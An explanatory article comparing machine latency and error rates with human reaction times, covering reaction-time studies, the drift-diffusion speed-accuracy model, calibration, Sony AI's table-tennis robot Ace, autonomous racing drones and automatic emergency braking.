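# Can AI systems make fewer errors and react faster than humans, and where does the advantage fail?

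## What is being compared: reaction speed, error rate and unfamiliar inputs

Automated systems respond sooner than people in many tasks and make fewer errors in some, but a system can have either advantage without the other. A car that brakes within a quarter of a second may still brake for a shadow, and a program that reads X-rays with few mistakes is little more useful if it finishes in a second rather than a minute. Researchers have measured both speed and errors in sport, emergency braking, robotaxis (driverless cars for hire that operate within a defined area and set of conditions), breast cancer screening, image recognition, the board game Go and office work with language models. In all of these fields, the result depends on when timing starts, what counts as an error, which people the system is compared with, and how closely the inputs resemble those its developers used to build it.

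### From event to action

A response has four stages: sensing an event, recognising what it is, deciding what to do and starting to act. A person's reaction time runs from the moment the event becomes visible to the start of the action. The equivalent for a machine is latency, which is measured from the moment the event reaches its sensors. Engineers usually build the stages as a chain of software modules, which adds delay, as *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (Amaritei, Blackadder and colleagues, 2026) points out for driverless race cars.

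People react fastest when they have almost nothing to recognise and nothing to decide. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) asked 1,469 New Zealand adults to press a button whenever a black-and-white bull's-eye flashed on a screen. The mean was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after subtracting the delays of the monitor and mouse. Subtracting the time taken by the press itself, measured in a separate finger-tapping test, left about 131 milliseconds for detecting the flash. Earlier large studies reported means from 233 to almost 400 milliseconds, and Woods and colleagues suspect that part of the spread comes from computer delays, which can add as much as 100 milliseconds.

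Reaction time more than doubles when people have to choose between responses. In a companion experiment with volunteers from the same pool, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Age-related slowing of response selection and production*, showed coloured letters one at a time. Participants pressed one button for a blue P and the other for anything else, and took 550 milliseconds on average. Subtracting the simple reaction time leaves 319 milliseconds for telling the letters apart and picking a button. Participants took longer to reject letters that resembled the target, averaging 577 milliseconds for a blue F and 527 for an orange F, which differs from the target in both colour and shape.

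Drivers brake with a foot, which reacts more slowly than a hand. In *Neural Bases of Age-Related Sensorimotor Slowing in the Upper and Lower Limbs*, younger adults responded to a visual signal in 222 milliseconds by hand and 257 by foot. A driver's foot also often has to move from another pedal first. Accident investigators divide the rest of the reaction time into stages. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* gives an average of 0.45 seconds for processing the information. *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions* adds the time the foot takes to reach the pedal, the time before the pedal moves and the time before the vehicle starts to convert that movement. It reports that experts assume 0.8 to 1.3 seconds for a braking reaction, which includes the car's delay as well as the driver's.

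A driver's reaction time also depends on what the driver expects. In *Evaluation of Driver's Reaction Time Measured in Driving Simulator*, Čulík, Kalašová and Štefancová (2022) tested 30 young drivers in a simulator by having an animal run out from behind a tree. The drivers were concentrating but did not expect an obstacle, and they braked after 0.73 seconds on average. For normal driving, *Event-Based Safety Indicator Analysis of a Surround View Monitoring (SVM)-Based Pedestrian Detection* gives an average of roughly 1.25 to 1.5 seconds and adds that road designers commonly assume 2.5 seconds to leave a margin.

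Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times*, doubt that any fixed reaction time describes an emergency. An influential review from 2000 had put reaction time at 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for a fully anticipated event, 1.25 for a common but unexpected one such as brake lights, and 1.5 for a real surprise. Markkula and colleagues analysed recordings of 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes. They measured urgency by how fast the vehicle ahead was growing in the driver's view, relative to its apparent size. Behaviour changed at a value of 0.2 per second, which means about five seconds to impact at constant speed. In 142 events, urgency had already reached or passed that value when the driver looked back after looking away, and in 141 of them braking began within a second. The average was 0.42 seconds, well below the review's 1.5 seconds for a surprise. Markkula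 and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is biased, because it contains only crashes and near-crashes and so leaves out drivers who reacted early and gently. The results still show that the same people can react slowly or quickly depending on how obvious the danger is.

Reaction time is also hard to measure in real traffic because there is often no clear moment to start the clock, such as when the car in front slows gradually. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) adopts the proposal to start the clock when evidence begins to contradict what the driver expected. This is sensible, but the starting point then depends on a model of the driver's expectations, whereas a button-press experiment needs only a timestamp.

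Single-number comparisons are therefore unreliable. Amaritei and colleagues report a latency of 277 milliseconds for the software of their university's student race car. That is less than half the 600 to 700 milliseconds they give for human drivers, but longer than the 231 milliseconds of the New Zealand button-pressers. (They take the range for drivers from Čulík and colleagues, whose mean for the unexpected obstacle is slightly above it.) Amaritei and colleagues caution that equating human reaction time with computational latency might not be adequate. An experienced racing driver has a good idea of what could happen next and only has to correct it, while a person who must take over a vehicle with no prior information can need six to eight seconds.

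### Trading speed for accuracy

Quick answers are more often wrong. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces the first demonstration of this for choices to 1911, when the psychologist Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and sorted their answers by how long they took. Later experimenters found the same pattern in monkeys, bumblebees and ants choosing a nest. The dominant explanation is that a decision maker gathers noisy evidence bit by bit and answers once there is enough of it. Gathering more evidence averages out the noise but delays the answer.

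The drift-diffusion model turns this into mathematics. Picture a point that starts at zero, midway between two boundaries: +a for the right answer and −a for the wrong one. Evidence pushes the point towards +a at an average rate v, the drift, while random noise of strength s jostles it in both directions. Whichever boundary the point touches first settles the answer. Two formulas follow:

- Probability of an error = 1 / (1 + exp(2av/s²))
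- Mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows from 0. *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (Srivastava, Holmes and Simen, 2016) gives equivalent expressions in different notation. The paper models the response time that an experimenter records as the decision time plus a fixed delay for sensing and moving, called the non-decision time.

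With v and s set to 1 and the boundaries at a = 1, the decision maker errs 11.9% of the time and takes 0.76 time units on average. Moving the boundaries out to a = 2 cuts errors to 1.8% and raises the average time to 1.93 units. At a = 3, errors fall to about 0.25% and the time rises to 2.99 units. Each step outwards adds roughly one unit of time and removes most of the remaining errors.

Now suppose that a person and a machine receive evidence of the same quality, v = s = 1, but nerves and muscles delay the person by 1.3 units, while sensors and motors delay the machine by only 0.1 (both delays are invented for illustration). With boundaries at 1, the person responds after 2.06 units and errs 11.9% of the time. With the same boundaries, the machine has the same error rate but responds after 0.86 units. If its designers move the boundaries to 2, it responds after 2.03 units, only slightly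 sooner than the person, but its error rate falls to 1.8%. Designers can therefore use the machine's shorter delay to make it faster, more accurate, or some of both.

Better evidence improves speed and accuracy together. If improved sensors or better training double the drift to v = 2 with the boundaries at 1, errors drop to 1.8% and the decision takes only 0.48 units. A machine that is both faster and more accurate than people therefore has a higher drift, a shorter non-decision time, or both. Its designers still face the trade-off and could give up some speed for more accuracy, or the reverse.

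People shift their boundaries when given a reason. Heitz describes experiments that prompt the shift with instructions, deadlines, or a points scheme that penalises slowness more than error. In *Autistic and non-autistic children's perceptual decision-making in visual orientation and motion tasks*, researchers asked children to favour accuracy and then fitted the model to their answers. The boundaries moved apart and the drift did not change, as expected under the model. But the non-decision time also grew, and Heitz notes other work in which the strength of the sensory signal changes along with the boundary. The two formulas are therefore only a good first approximation of how people trade speed for accuracy.

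### False alarms and misses

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make one, which may be counted in images, miles, moves or tasks. The rate means little unless that denominator is stated. For rare events such as fatal crashes, even a well-defined rate takes an enormous number of miles to estimate reliably.

Errors include both false alarms (acting when nothing was there) and misses (failing to act when something was). Even the button-press experiment had both. Woods and colleagues counted any press earlier than 110 milliseconds or later than a full second after the flash as a false alarm. No one can see and respond in under 110 milliseconds, and a very late press is probably not a response to the flash. False alarms made up 3.2% of responses, and people missed about 3% of the flashes.

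Most detectors, human or machine, produce something like a score and act when it exceeds a threshold. For example, an imaginary braking system encounters 1,000 objects on or near the road, of which 20 are real obstacles and 980 are harmless, such as shadows, plastic bags and steam from a drain. The system scores each object's danger from 0 to 10.

| The car brakes at a score of | Obstacles it misses (of 20) | Harmless objects it brakes for (of 980) | All errors (of 1,000) |
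|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| 7 or more | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 80 | 81 |

The system can distinguish obstacles equally well in every row. Only the threshold its makers set changes, which trades misses for false alarms. The last column shows why one overall error rate can mislead. At the setting with the lowest overall rate, 1.3%, the car hits half of the obstacles, and a car that never braked would score 2.0%. Which row is best depends on how much worse a collision is than a needless stop on a busy road, and arithmetic alone cannot settle that.

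A comparison between a person and a machine therefore needs both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. If the machine misses fewer hazards but raises more false alarms, it may only have a lower threshold for responding. If it does better on both, it tells hazards from harmless things more reliably. Among the button-pressers, those who gave more false alarms also missed more flashes. A difference in caution alone would not produce that pattern, so they were worse at the task.

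### Better than which humans?

Whether an AI system is better than humans depends on which humans it is compared with. Accident statistics average over all drivers, including those who were tired, distracted or drunk. Čulík and colleagues cite an experiment in which a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08% lengthened drivers' reaction times at a pedestrian crossing by 94%. An automated driver may beat that average with little advantage beyond never being drunk or distracted.

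An attentive driver is a harder standard, but crash records don't reliably show who was attentive, so engineers model such a driver instead. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes simulated conflicts in which Waymo, a robotaxi company, compares its software with a modelled driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", or NIEON. The model's response times are based on data from real drivers who had their eyes on the road, and they lengthen when a conflict builds up gradually. Changing one constant makes the modelled driver react faster or slower, much like choosing a higher or lower percentile of the human population. Waymo ties the choice to a minimum level of acceptable risk. Still, Waymo is setting the strictness of its own test, so readers need to know the constant to judge the result.

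*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of such benchmarks, also covers the "competent" driver in United Nations rules for automated vehicles. According to the survey, a benchmark driver should closely reproduce real behaviour, adapt to different situations and be interpretable. These requirements are demanding because urgency alone strongly changed braking in the recordings that Markkula and colleagues studied.

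Experts react faster than other people, but the size of their lead depends on the task, and experience seems to help mostly with recognising what matters. For a plain button press, Amaritei and colleagues quote about 330 milliseconds for elite racing drivers and 370 for other people, a gap of some 11%. The gap is much larger for spotting a developing hazard. In *The neural basis of hazard perception differences between novice and experienced drivers*, a small brain-scanner study, novices took 3.58 seconds on average and experienced drivers took 1.32.

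A machine that starts to brake 0.7 seconds after a hazard appears would be about twice as fast as the average for normal driving, level with the focused young drivers in the simulator, and clearly slower than drivers who look up to find a car looming in front of them. An advertiser, a regulator and a sceptic could therefore each choose an accurate figure and reach a different conclusion, although the comparison is rough because the studies start timing at different moments.

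### Unfamiliar inputs, calibration and confident error

Measurements of speed and error may not hold for inputs unlike those tested. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs developers used to train or tune a system and those it receives in use. For example, a camera system trained on dry summer roads may be used in snow, or a program trained on images from one hospital's scanner may receive images from another make. Sometimes each input looks familiar and only the proportions change. On the original road, where 20 objects in 1,000 were real obstacles, 16 of the braking system's 36 stops were justified. If the same system, with its threshold still at 7, were used on a quieter road with only 2 real obstacles per 1,000 objects, fewer than one stop in ten would be justified. Distribution shift also affects people, such as those driving on ice for the first time.

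A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives many answers with 90% confidence, about 90 in 100 of them should be correct. If only 70 are, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Calibration is separate from skill. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning, in a city where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Calibration also depends on the inputs used to measure it, so a system that is well calibrated on familiar inputs may be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar ones, which is a well-known weakness of neural networks.

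A confident error is a wrong output with high stated confidence, or a wrong action that the system takes without slowing, stopping or asking. It is worse than an ordinary error because it gives nobody a reason to step in. The drift-diffusion formulas illustrate the difference. With the boundaries kept at 2, weakening the evidence by reducing v from 1 to 0.25, as fog might, raises the error rate from 1.8% to 26.9%. It also lengthens the average decision from 1.93 units to 3.70, and this delay is a warning. If the evidence is instead strong and misleading, with v at −1, it pushes steadily towards the wrong boundary. The answer is then wrong 98.2% of the time, but the average decision still takes 1.93 units, so there is no delay to warn anyone. Many neural networks take the same time over every input, so stated confidence has to provide the warning instead. They can fail in the same two ways,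 with low confidence that gives a warning or with high confidence in something false.

Some systems can stop or ask for help instead of deciding. In the model, the system could hand a case to someone else if the point has reached neither boundary after, say, three time units. With the boundaries still at 2, this rule would hand over about 47% of the decisions in fog but only about 16% of those with misleading evidence, the same share as when the evidence is strong and sound. Most of the confident errors would therefore get through. In practice, designers more often set a minimum confidence, below which a radiologist looks at the scan or a car pulls over.

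Error rates are harder to compare when a program can pass cases to a person. Suppose one program answers all 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong, while another answers 900, gets 9 wrong and passes the other 100 to a person. The error rates are 5% and 1%, but the second covers only the cases the program kept, which were presumably easier. If the person gets 10 of the 100 wrong, the combined total is 19 errors in 1,000. That is still well below 50, but it takes a person's time and delays one case in ten. Passing cases on is impractical when a person has no time to answer, as in emergency braking. Stopping is not always safe either, since a car that halts on a railway crossing could be hit by a train.

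## Robots against champions in table tennis and drone racing

Fast sports, like emergency braking, leave a machine no time to pass a hard case to a person. Machines have both beaten and lost to professionals at table tennis and world champions at drone racing. They rarely lost because they reacted too slowly. Reaction speed mattered less than precision on a known course, where developers can prepare the machine for almost everything it will meet, and recovery after a disturbance, such as a ball clipping the net or a drone knocking against a gate.

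### How Ace tracks and returns the ball

Sony AI, a research division of Sony, began work on its table tennis robot, Ace, in 2020. Other teams had built such robots since 1983, but they often tested them against beginners or amateurs, with modified equipment that limited the ball's speed and spin, according to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026), the press release for Sony's paper in *Nature*. The full game is much harder, with ball speeds of more than 20 metres per second and spin of more than 160 turns per second, according to Sony AI's *Ace Research Project*. Spin curves the ball's flight and changes its bounce, so a robot that misjudges the spin will also misjudge where the ball is going.

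Nine conventional cameras each take 200 pictures a second, and software combines their views to locate the ball to within millimetres. At 20 metres per second the ball moves 10 centimetres between pictures, so the pictures are close enough together to trace its path. Spin is harder to measure this way. A ball turning 160 times a second makes four-fifths of a turn between pictures, which looks the same as a fifth of a turn in the opposite direction.

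Three more cameras measure the ball's spin with event-based sensors. Each pixel of an event-based sensor sends a signal only when its brightness changes, with timing finer than a millisecond, whereas a conventional camera records the whole scene at fixed intervals. Moving mirrors and a telephoto lens keep each of the three cameras on the ball. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) says they measure spin up to 700 times a second.

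A neural network called the policy converts the measurements into movements of the arm. Sony AI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. All the training took place in a simulation, with starting positions based on recordings of human play. The team then ran the policy on the real robot without further training.

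During training, a second network, the critic, estimated how much reward the policy was likely to earn. Sony AI gave the critic the exact state of the simulated ball, which no player has in a match, but gave the policy only imperfect readings like those from real sensors. With the critic's feedback, the policy learned to combine its readings and anticipate the ball's path. Peter Dürr, who leads the project, had not believed this would work on a physical robot. In a match, a separate part of the software picks the kind of shot to play, and the policy carries it out, updating its commands 1,000 times a second.

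The arm has eight joints, two that slide and six that rotate. Dürr says in Onmanorama's *Robot 'Ace' outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026) that competitive shots need at least eight: three to position the racket, two to angle it and three to give the shot its speed and strength. The robot has a cup that holds the ball, so it can serve with one arm.

### Twenty milliseconds against 230

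According to Sony AI, Ace has a latency of 20.2 milliseconds, while elite players have a reaction time of roughly 230 milliseconds. Ace takes 10.2 milliseconds to see and locate the ball, and another 10 to compute a movement and start moving its arm. Elite players' reaction time is almost the same as the average for ordinary adults who press a button when they see a flash, so their skill probably doesn't come from faster reflexes.

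Human players also cannot rely on reflexes alone. Without air resistance, a ball at 20 metres per second would travel 4.6 metres in 230 milliseconds, and the table is only 2.74 metres long. A player who waited for the ball to leave the opponent's racket would often be too late for the fastest shots. Players still return many of them, presumably because they start to move earlier, guided by the opponent's position, swing and habits. The same ball travels only about 40 centimetres before Ace begins to respond, so Ace has much less need to guess.

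The elevenfold difference in speed therefore overstates Ace's advantage over a player who anticipates well. Anticipation does not help when the ball clips the net and changes course, so low latency should matter most there. Sony AI (2026) reports in its announcement of the research that Ace reacted quickly to such balls, although they are rare and hard to simulate. This is some evidence that Ace can recover after a disturbance, but Sony AI does not say there what share of these balls Ace returned.

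### Why Ace lost to professionals at first

In April 2025 Ace played seven people under the rules of the Japanese professional league, with licensed umpires. Five were elite players with more than ten years' experience who trained for an average of 20 hours a week. The other two, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, were professionals in the league. Nature Asia reports that Ace won three of its five matches against the elite players and lost both matches against the professionals, winning only one game across the two. At least one of the elite players had faced the robot before.

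Ace won 16 points directly from its serve against the elite players, who together won eight that way. Its returns were less reliable. Sony AI reports that Ace returned over 75% of balls with spins of up to 450 radians per second, or about 72 turns per second, but the fastest spins in the game are more than twice that.

Low latency lets the arm start moving sooner, but it doesn't make the arm move faster or hit harder. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, says in *Inside Project Ace* that the April version did not hit the ball as hard or with as much spin as people did. Its shots would therefore have been easier to return.

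The simulation also overestimated air resistance at high ball speeds, so smashes that landed on the table in simulation flew too far in reality. The team discovered this error as Ace met stronger opponents. It is a case of distribution shift, because they had tuned the ball model on slower play. Lower latency would not have helped, because the robot would still have made the wrong stroke.

Training also gave Ace a tendency to hit the ball sooner after the bounce than people do, even when moving back from the table would allow a better shot. Dürr dislikes this habit, which may limit the variety of Ace's play. Ace had mostly learned individual strokes, and Stone sees room for improvement in tactics (the choice of shots within a rally) and in strategy over a whole match.

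### What changed before the wins of 2026

In December 2025, Ace played four new opponents. It beat both elite players and one of the two professionals, Mayuka Taira. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) then lists nine sessions of best-of-three matches against eight professionals, all with a current or recent world ranking.

| Opponent in 2026 | Best world ranking | External umpires | Ace's share of matches won |
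|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao (woman), 17 February | 195 | No | 100% |
| Shiomi (woman), 26 February | 32 | No | 75% |
| Ono (man), 4 March | 296 | No | 0% |
| Shiomi (woman), 18 March | 32 | No | 100% |
| Okano (man), 18 March | 179 | No | 100% |
| Kihara (woman), 25 March | 13 | Yes | 100% |
| Ryuzaki (man), 25 March | 99 | Yes | 33% |
| Igarashi (man), 25 March | 211 | Yes | 50% |
| Hirano (woman), 21 April | 5 | Yes | 100% |

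Ace won at least one match against seven of the eight opponents. The evidence is weaker than for the 2025 matches in *Nature*, because Sony AI reports these results itself and ran five of the nine sessions internally. But Ace beat the two highest-ranked opponents in sessions with external umpires, so lenient scoring can't explain the improvement.

Ace had a near-perfect record against the women and a mixed record against the men, although four men are a small sample. These results fit the estimate of Miu Hirano, who has two Olympic silver medals and thought Ace could reach the top ten among women but only around 50th place among men. In her experience it made no mistakes in a steady rally, but she expected men with a better serve or more power to break through its defence.

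Sony AI improved almost every part of the robot between the two sets of matches:

- It roughly doubled the size of the policy, to about 4.5 million adjustable numbers (weights), and made the critic about eight times larger. A single policy could now play nine kinds of shot, combining three directions with three types of spin.
- It added shots from matches against professionals to the training data and corrected its models of how the ball flies and bounces.
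- It fitted stronger motors to two joints and removed more than 4 kilograms from the base, which allowed more aggressive shots with more spin.
- It searched for serves more efficiently and tested them in simulation with varied ball tosses, so that fewer failed on the real robot.
- It cut the time for detecting the ball from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5.

If the other delays stayed the same, the faster detection cut total latency by about 7%, to about 18.7 milliseconds. Sony AI made the changes together, so it is impossible to tell from the match results how much each contributed. Ace's latency was already about eleven times shorter than a person's reaction time when the professionals beat it, so latency was not what had limited the robot.

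Professionals' shots left Ace less time to act, so Sony AI added a reward for anticipating the ball's flight and moving early towards the place where the robot would hit it. This made Ace's play more like a person's. Ace had to anticipate shots even with a latency of 20 milliseconds, because its arm still needed time to travel. It now hits the ball about as fast as its professional opponents, but it still cannot match their most extreme spin.

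### Is the match fair?

Ace tracks the ball with twelve special sensors and hits it with an arm built for table tennis, so its wins over humans might only reflect better equipment. Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, says in Fortune's *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (2026) that the team deliberately kept the robot's speed and reach comparable to those of an athlete who trains at least 20 hours a week. He says a "superhuman" robot would be very easy to build, because a machine could simply suck in the ball and shoot it out faster than anyone could return it. Sony AI wanted Ace to win through decisions and tactics instead.

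This answers the complaint about the arm but not the complaint about the cameras. No player can watch the ball from nine places at once or measure its spin hundreds of times a second. Sensors are part of how a machine reacts, so this advantage doesn't matter when asking whether it can react faster than a person. But it matters a great deal for Spranger's claim about tactics, because a player with much better information can win with worse decisions.

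The human players were also at a disadvantage because Ace was unlike anyone they had played. Hirano usually guesses what an opponent expects and whether a bad run has discouraged them, and she could do neither with a robot. She found its shots hard to predict because it moved into place, stopped and only then hit the ball. All eight professionals met Ace for the first time in 2026, whereas Sony AI had already trained it on other professionals' shots. People may do better with practice, although Shiomi won a quarter of her matches in February and none when she returned three weeks later.

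### Swift: fast and precise on one track

Drone racing allows a closer comparison, because a person and a program can fly the same aircraft. Pilots steer small four-rotor drones through a series of gates while wearing headsets that show the view from an onboard camera. Human racers can exceed 100 kilometres an hour, or 28 metres per second, and for years autonomous drones were far slower. In *MonoRace*, a paper from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) report that the top speed at an annual research competition was 0.6 metres per second in 2016 and 2.5 in 2019.

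Swift was the first autonomous drone to beat champions in head-to-head races (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023, *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*). It raced three human champions over three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates. All the drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion, and the pilots had a week to practise.

Swift won 15 of the 25 races: five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. If Swift and the pilots were evenly matched, Swift would still win at least 15 of 25 races about 21% of the time, so the race record alone is weak evidence that Swift was better. The lap times are stronger evidence, because Swift was faster on average and more consistent than the pilots over hundreds of laps. Its best race was also half a second faster than theirs. Swift was more consistent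 partly because the pilots did not try to set a fast time on every lap.

Swift had a latency of 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots. This helped it take off an average of 120 milliseconds before them, which is only about a quarter of its half-second lead over the fastest human race. Swift also gained time by accelerating harder and taking tighter turns. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that it had learned to optimise a longer stretch of the track, while pilots plan no further than one gate ahead.

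The equipment still differed in two ways. Swift had motion sensors on board, while a pilot on the ground can't feel the drone accelerate. But the pilots' cameras delivered 120 pictures a second, and Swift's delivered only 30.

Of Swift's ten defeats, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and two happened because the human pilot was faster. Swift had no information about its opponent, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind. A human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash.

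Kaufmann and colleagues also name two conditions that Swift could not handle. They had not trained it to recover after a crash, whereas human pilots can crash at full speed and still finish if the drone can fly. Swift also needed the track to look much as it had during training, so a change in lighting could make it fail. Its precision depended on detailed preparation for that one track. The team had recorded flights there with an external motion-tracking system and used the data to make the simulation more realistic.

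### How Delft's drone beat three champions

The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) ruled out this kind of preparation. For its April 2025 race, the organisers supplied the drones, each with one camera and a set of motion sensors. They banned external tracking at every stage and did not let teams measure the track precisely. The drones flew two laps of a course with 11 square gates, whose openings were 1.5 metres wide.

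The Delft drone first finds the gates with a camera that takes 90 pictures a second. Software crops each picture to the area where the next gates should appear, and a neural network marks the pixels that belong to a gate. Because these marks can have ragged or rounded corners, a second program finds the straight edges, extends them and takes the points where they cross as the corners. The drone stores a map of the gates and their size, so it can calculate its position from where the corners appear in the picture.

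The next step, state estimation, tracks the drone's position, speed and orientation between pictures. Motion sensors report acceleration 1,000 times a second and rotation 2,000 times a second. A standard method called a Kalman filter updates the estimate with each reading. Small errors build up, and the filter corrects them when the camera provides a new position.

Each position estimate from the camera is slightly out of date when it arrives. At 20 metres per second, a drone moves 34 centimetres in 17 milliseconds, the image delay that Bahnam and colleagues used in a simulation of the Abu Dhabi track. Their filter corrects the drone's estimated position at the moment the camera took the picture, then recalculates the movement since then. In the simulation, this reduced the typical position error from 29 centimetres to 10. The drone makes up for some of the delay by predicting, as a table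 tennis player does.

A small neural network then sends commands straight to the four motors 500 times a second. On most racing drones, including Swift, a network or pilot sets a target thrust and rate of turn, and a separate controller works out the motor speeds. Removing that controller saves time and avoids its unpredictable behaviour when the motors are close to their limits. The Delft network can change a motor command from zero to full power in 2 milliseconds, the interval between commands. The drone's whole latency is longer because a new picture arrives only every 11 milliseconds and takes further time to process.

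The team trained the network in simulation and randomly varied the drone's physical properties so that the network would cope with differences between the simulated drone and the real one. The team trained several versions, some for speed and others for safety, and flew them during the competition.

| Network | Average time when it finished | Real flights completed | Simulated flights completed |
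|---|---|---|---|
| M16 | 16.56 seconds | 1 of 4 | 94 of 100 |
| M17 | 17.28 seconds | 5 of 7 | 86 of 100 |
| M18 | 18.76 seconds | 8 of 12 | 86 of 100 |
| M19 | 19.56 seconds | 5 of 7 | 100 of 100 |
| M22 | 22.03 seconds | 7 of 9 | 98 of 100 |
| M23 | 23.69 seconds | 38 of 43 | 100 of 100 |

The fastest network crashed most often and the slowest least often, although several of the numbers are too small to rank the versions in between. This resembles the trade-off between speed and accuracy in human decisions, but here the cause is that a faster drone puts more strain on its sensors and has less room to correct an error before the next gate. The simulation was good at predicting finishing times but bad at predicting crashes, because it did not accurately reproduce the drone's errors in estimating its position from pictures.

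In the knockout tournament against human pilots, Delft used M17 in the quarter-final and finished in 17.18 seconds. It switched to M16 for the semi-final and won in 16.59 seconds. Delft also won the final, against a pilot named Yuki, but the organisers' results list no finishing time for either drone. The fastest human time in the tournament was 19.14 seconds, in a race between the two beaten semi-finalists.

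Both sides often failed to finish. The human pilots recorded a time in six of their ten starts and the autonomous drones in two of six, both of them Delft's. The other three autonomous teams went out in the quarter-finals without a time. M17 completed five of its seven flights, so it was at least as reliable as the pilots, and it was nearly two seconds faster than their best time. But to finish almost every flight, Delft's drone had to slow down so much that the best pilots would have beaten it.

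### Recovering from a disturbance

Delft's drone coped well with some sensor failures. Hard turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its limit, and the false readings caused errors in the position estimate and several crashes. The team added a check that compares each reading with the acceleration predicted by a model of the drone, and uses the prediction instead if the two differ too much. M17 completed two flights and crashed twice before this change, and completed all three flights afterwards.

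Electrical interference also spoiled between 8% and 75% of the pictures on ten recorded flights. The drone could complete the course with half of its pictures damaged, because the software rejected gate corners that did not fit the predicted position and relied on motion sensors until a good picture arrived. On the flight with 75% damage, it flew more than 25 metres without a usable picture and passed through one gate before hitting the next.

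It had no such protection against other drones, because Delft had not given it a way to detect them. This did no harm in the races against people, but in a separate race between four autonomous drones, it lapped slower ones, flew into another team's aircraft and finished third. Bahnam and colleagues also note that its vision depends on rectangular gates, whereas people adapt to other shapes without training.

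A collision could make the Delft drone's calculated positions wrong even if it could still fly, because its camera sat on a flexible mount and an impact could change the camera's angle. An error of two degrees visibly misplaced the predicted outline of a gate. After a crash or repair, the team flew a lap with one of the safer networks and used the recorded pictures to work out the new angle. This method restored the drone's precision between flights but could not correct the angle during a race.

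A human pilot, Minchan Kim, won the next A2RL contest, in January 2026. His opponent was a drone from TII Racing, one of the teams that had gone out in the 2025 quarter-finals. Kim won 5 to 4 after the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. A margin of one is weak evidence of which was faster, but the deciding failure was one that Kaufmann and colleagues had described in 2023. A pilot can often continue after a collision, while an autonomous drone that has lost its position or balance may be unable to regain it.

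## Emergency braking: production systems and learned driving models

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has a much narrower job than a racing drone. It monitors the road while a person drives and brakes only when a crash is close and the driver has not prevented it. Crash records suggest that it roughly halves the rate at which cars run into the vehicle in front. Newer software that learns to drive the whole car from camera images has done far worse in tests with a pedestrian or a stopped car in its path, sometimes despite recognising the hazard.

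### From detection to full braking

An automatic emergency braking (AEB) system uses a camera, a radar or both to detect objects ahead. Its software tracks each object and estimates its distance and closing speed. It also has to predict whether the object's path will cross the car's, because an oncoming car in the next lane approaches quickly but normally passes by.

The software calculates the time to collision with an object in the car's path by dividing the distance by the closing speed. If a car is travelling at 25 metres per second and the car 20 metres ahead is travelling at 15, the gap closes at 10 metres per second and the time to collision is 2 seconds. The formula assumes that neither vehicle changes speed, so the system repeats the calculation continually. It warns the driver when the time falls below one threshold and brakes when it falls below a second, shorter one.

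Suppose a car travels at 16 metres per second (58 kilometres an hour) towards a stationary vehicle. Its brakes need 0.2 seconds to engage and then slow it by 8 metres per second every second, about the limit for a passenger car on a dry road. Once the brakes engage, the car needs 16 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in one second at its initial speed. The system must therefore trigger the brakes at a time to collision of at least 1.2 seconds.

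Triggering that early can cause unnecessary braking, because the vehicle ahead is often slowing to turn off and will leave the lane in time. If it clears the lane when the car behind is 1.1 seconds away, a system set to trigger at 1.2 seconds will already have braked, but one set to 1.0 will not. The table shows how the setting affects impact speed and false alarms. The impact speeds follow from the figures above, but the false-alarm figures are invented.

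| Brakes trigger at a time to collision of | Distance left when the brakes take hold | Impact speed if the obstacle is real | Needless braking per 1,000 harmless encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 16.0 metres | 0 | 40 |
| 1.0 seconds | 12.8 metres | 26 km/h | 15 |
| 0.8 seconds | 9.6 metres | 36 km/h | 5 |
| 0.6 seconds | 6.4 metres | 45 km/h | 1 |

Braking 0.2 seconds later turns a clean stop into a crash at 26 kilometres an hour, because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres. The car has still lost four-fifths of its kinetic energy by then, so a designer worried about false alarms may reasonably choose to brake later and accept a slower crash instead of preventing it.

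The choice gets harder as speed rises. At 32 metres per second (115 kilometres an hour), the car must start braking 2.2 seconds before it would reach the obstacle at its current speed, instead of 1.2. Swerving two metres to the side takes about 0.9 seconds at either speed, if the tyres can accelerate the car sideways at 5 metres per second squared. A motorway driver can therefore still steer round an obstacle well after it is too late to stop. A system that always braked early enough to stop would interrupt drivers who were about to steer round the obstacle.

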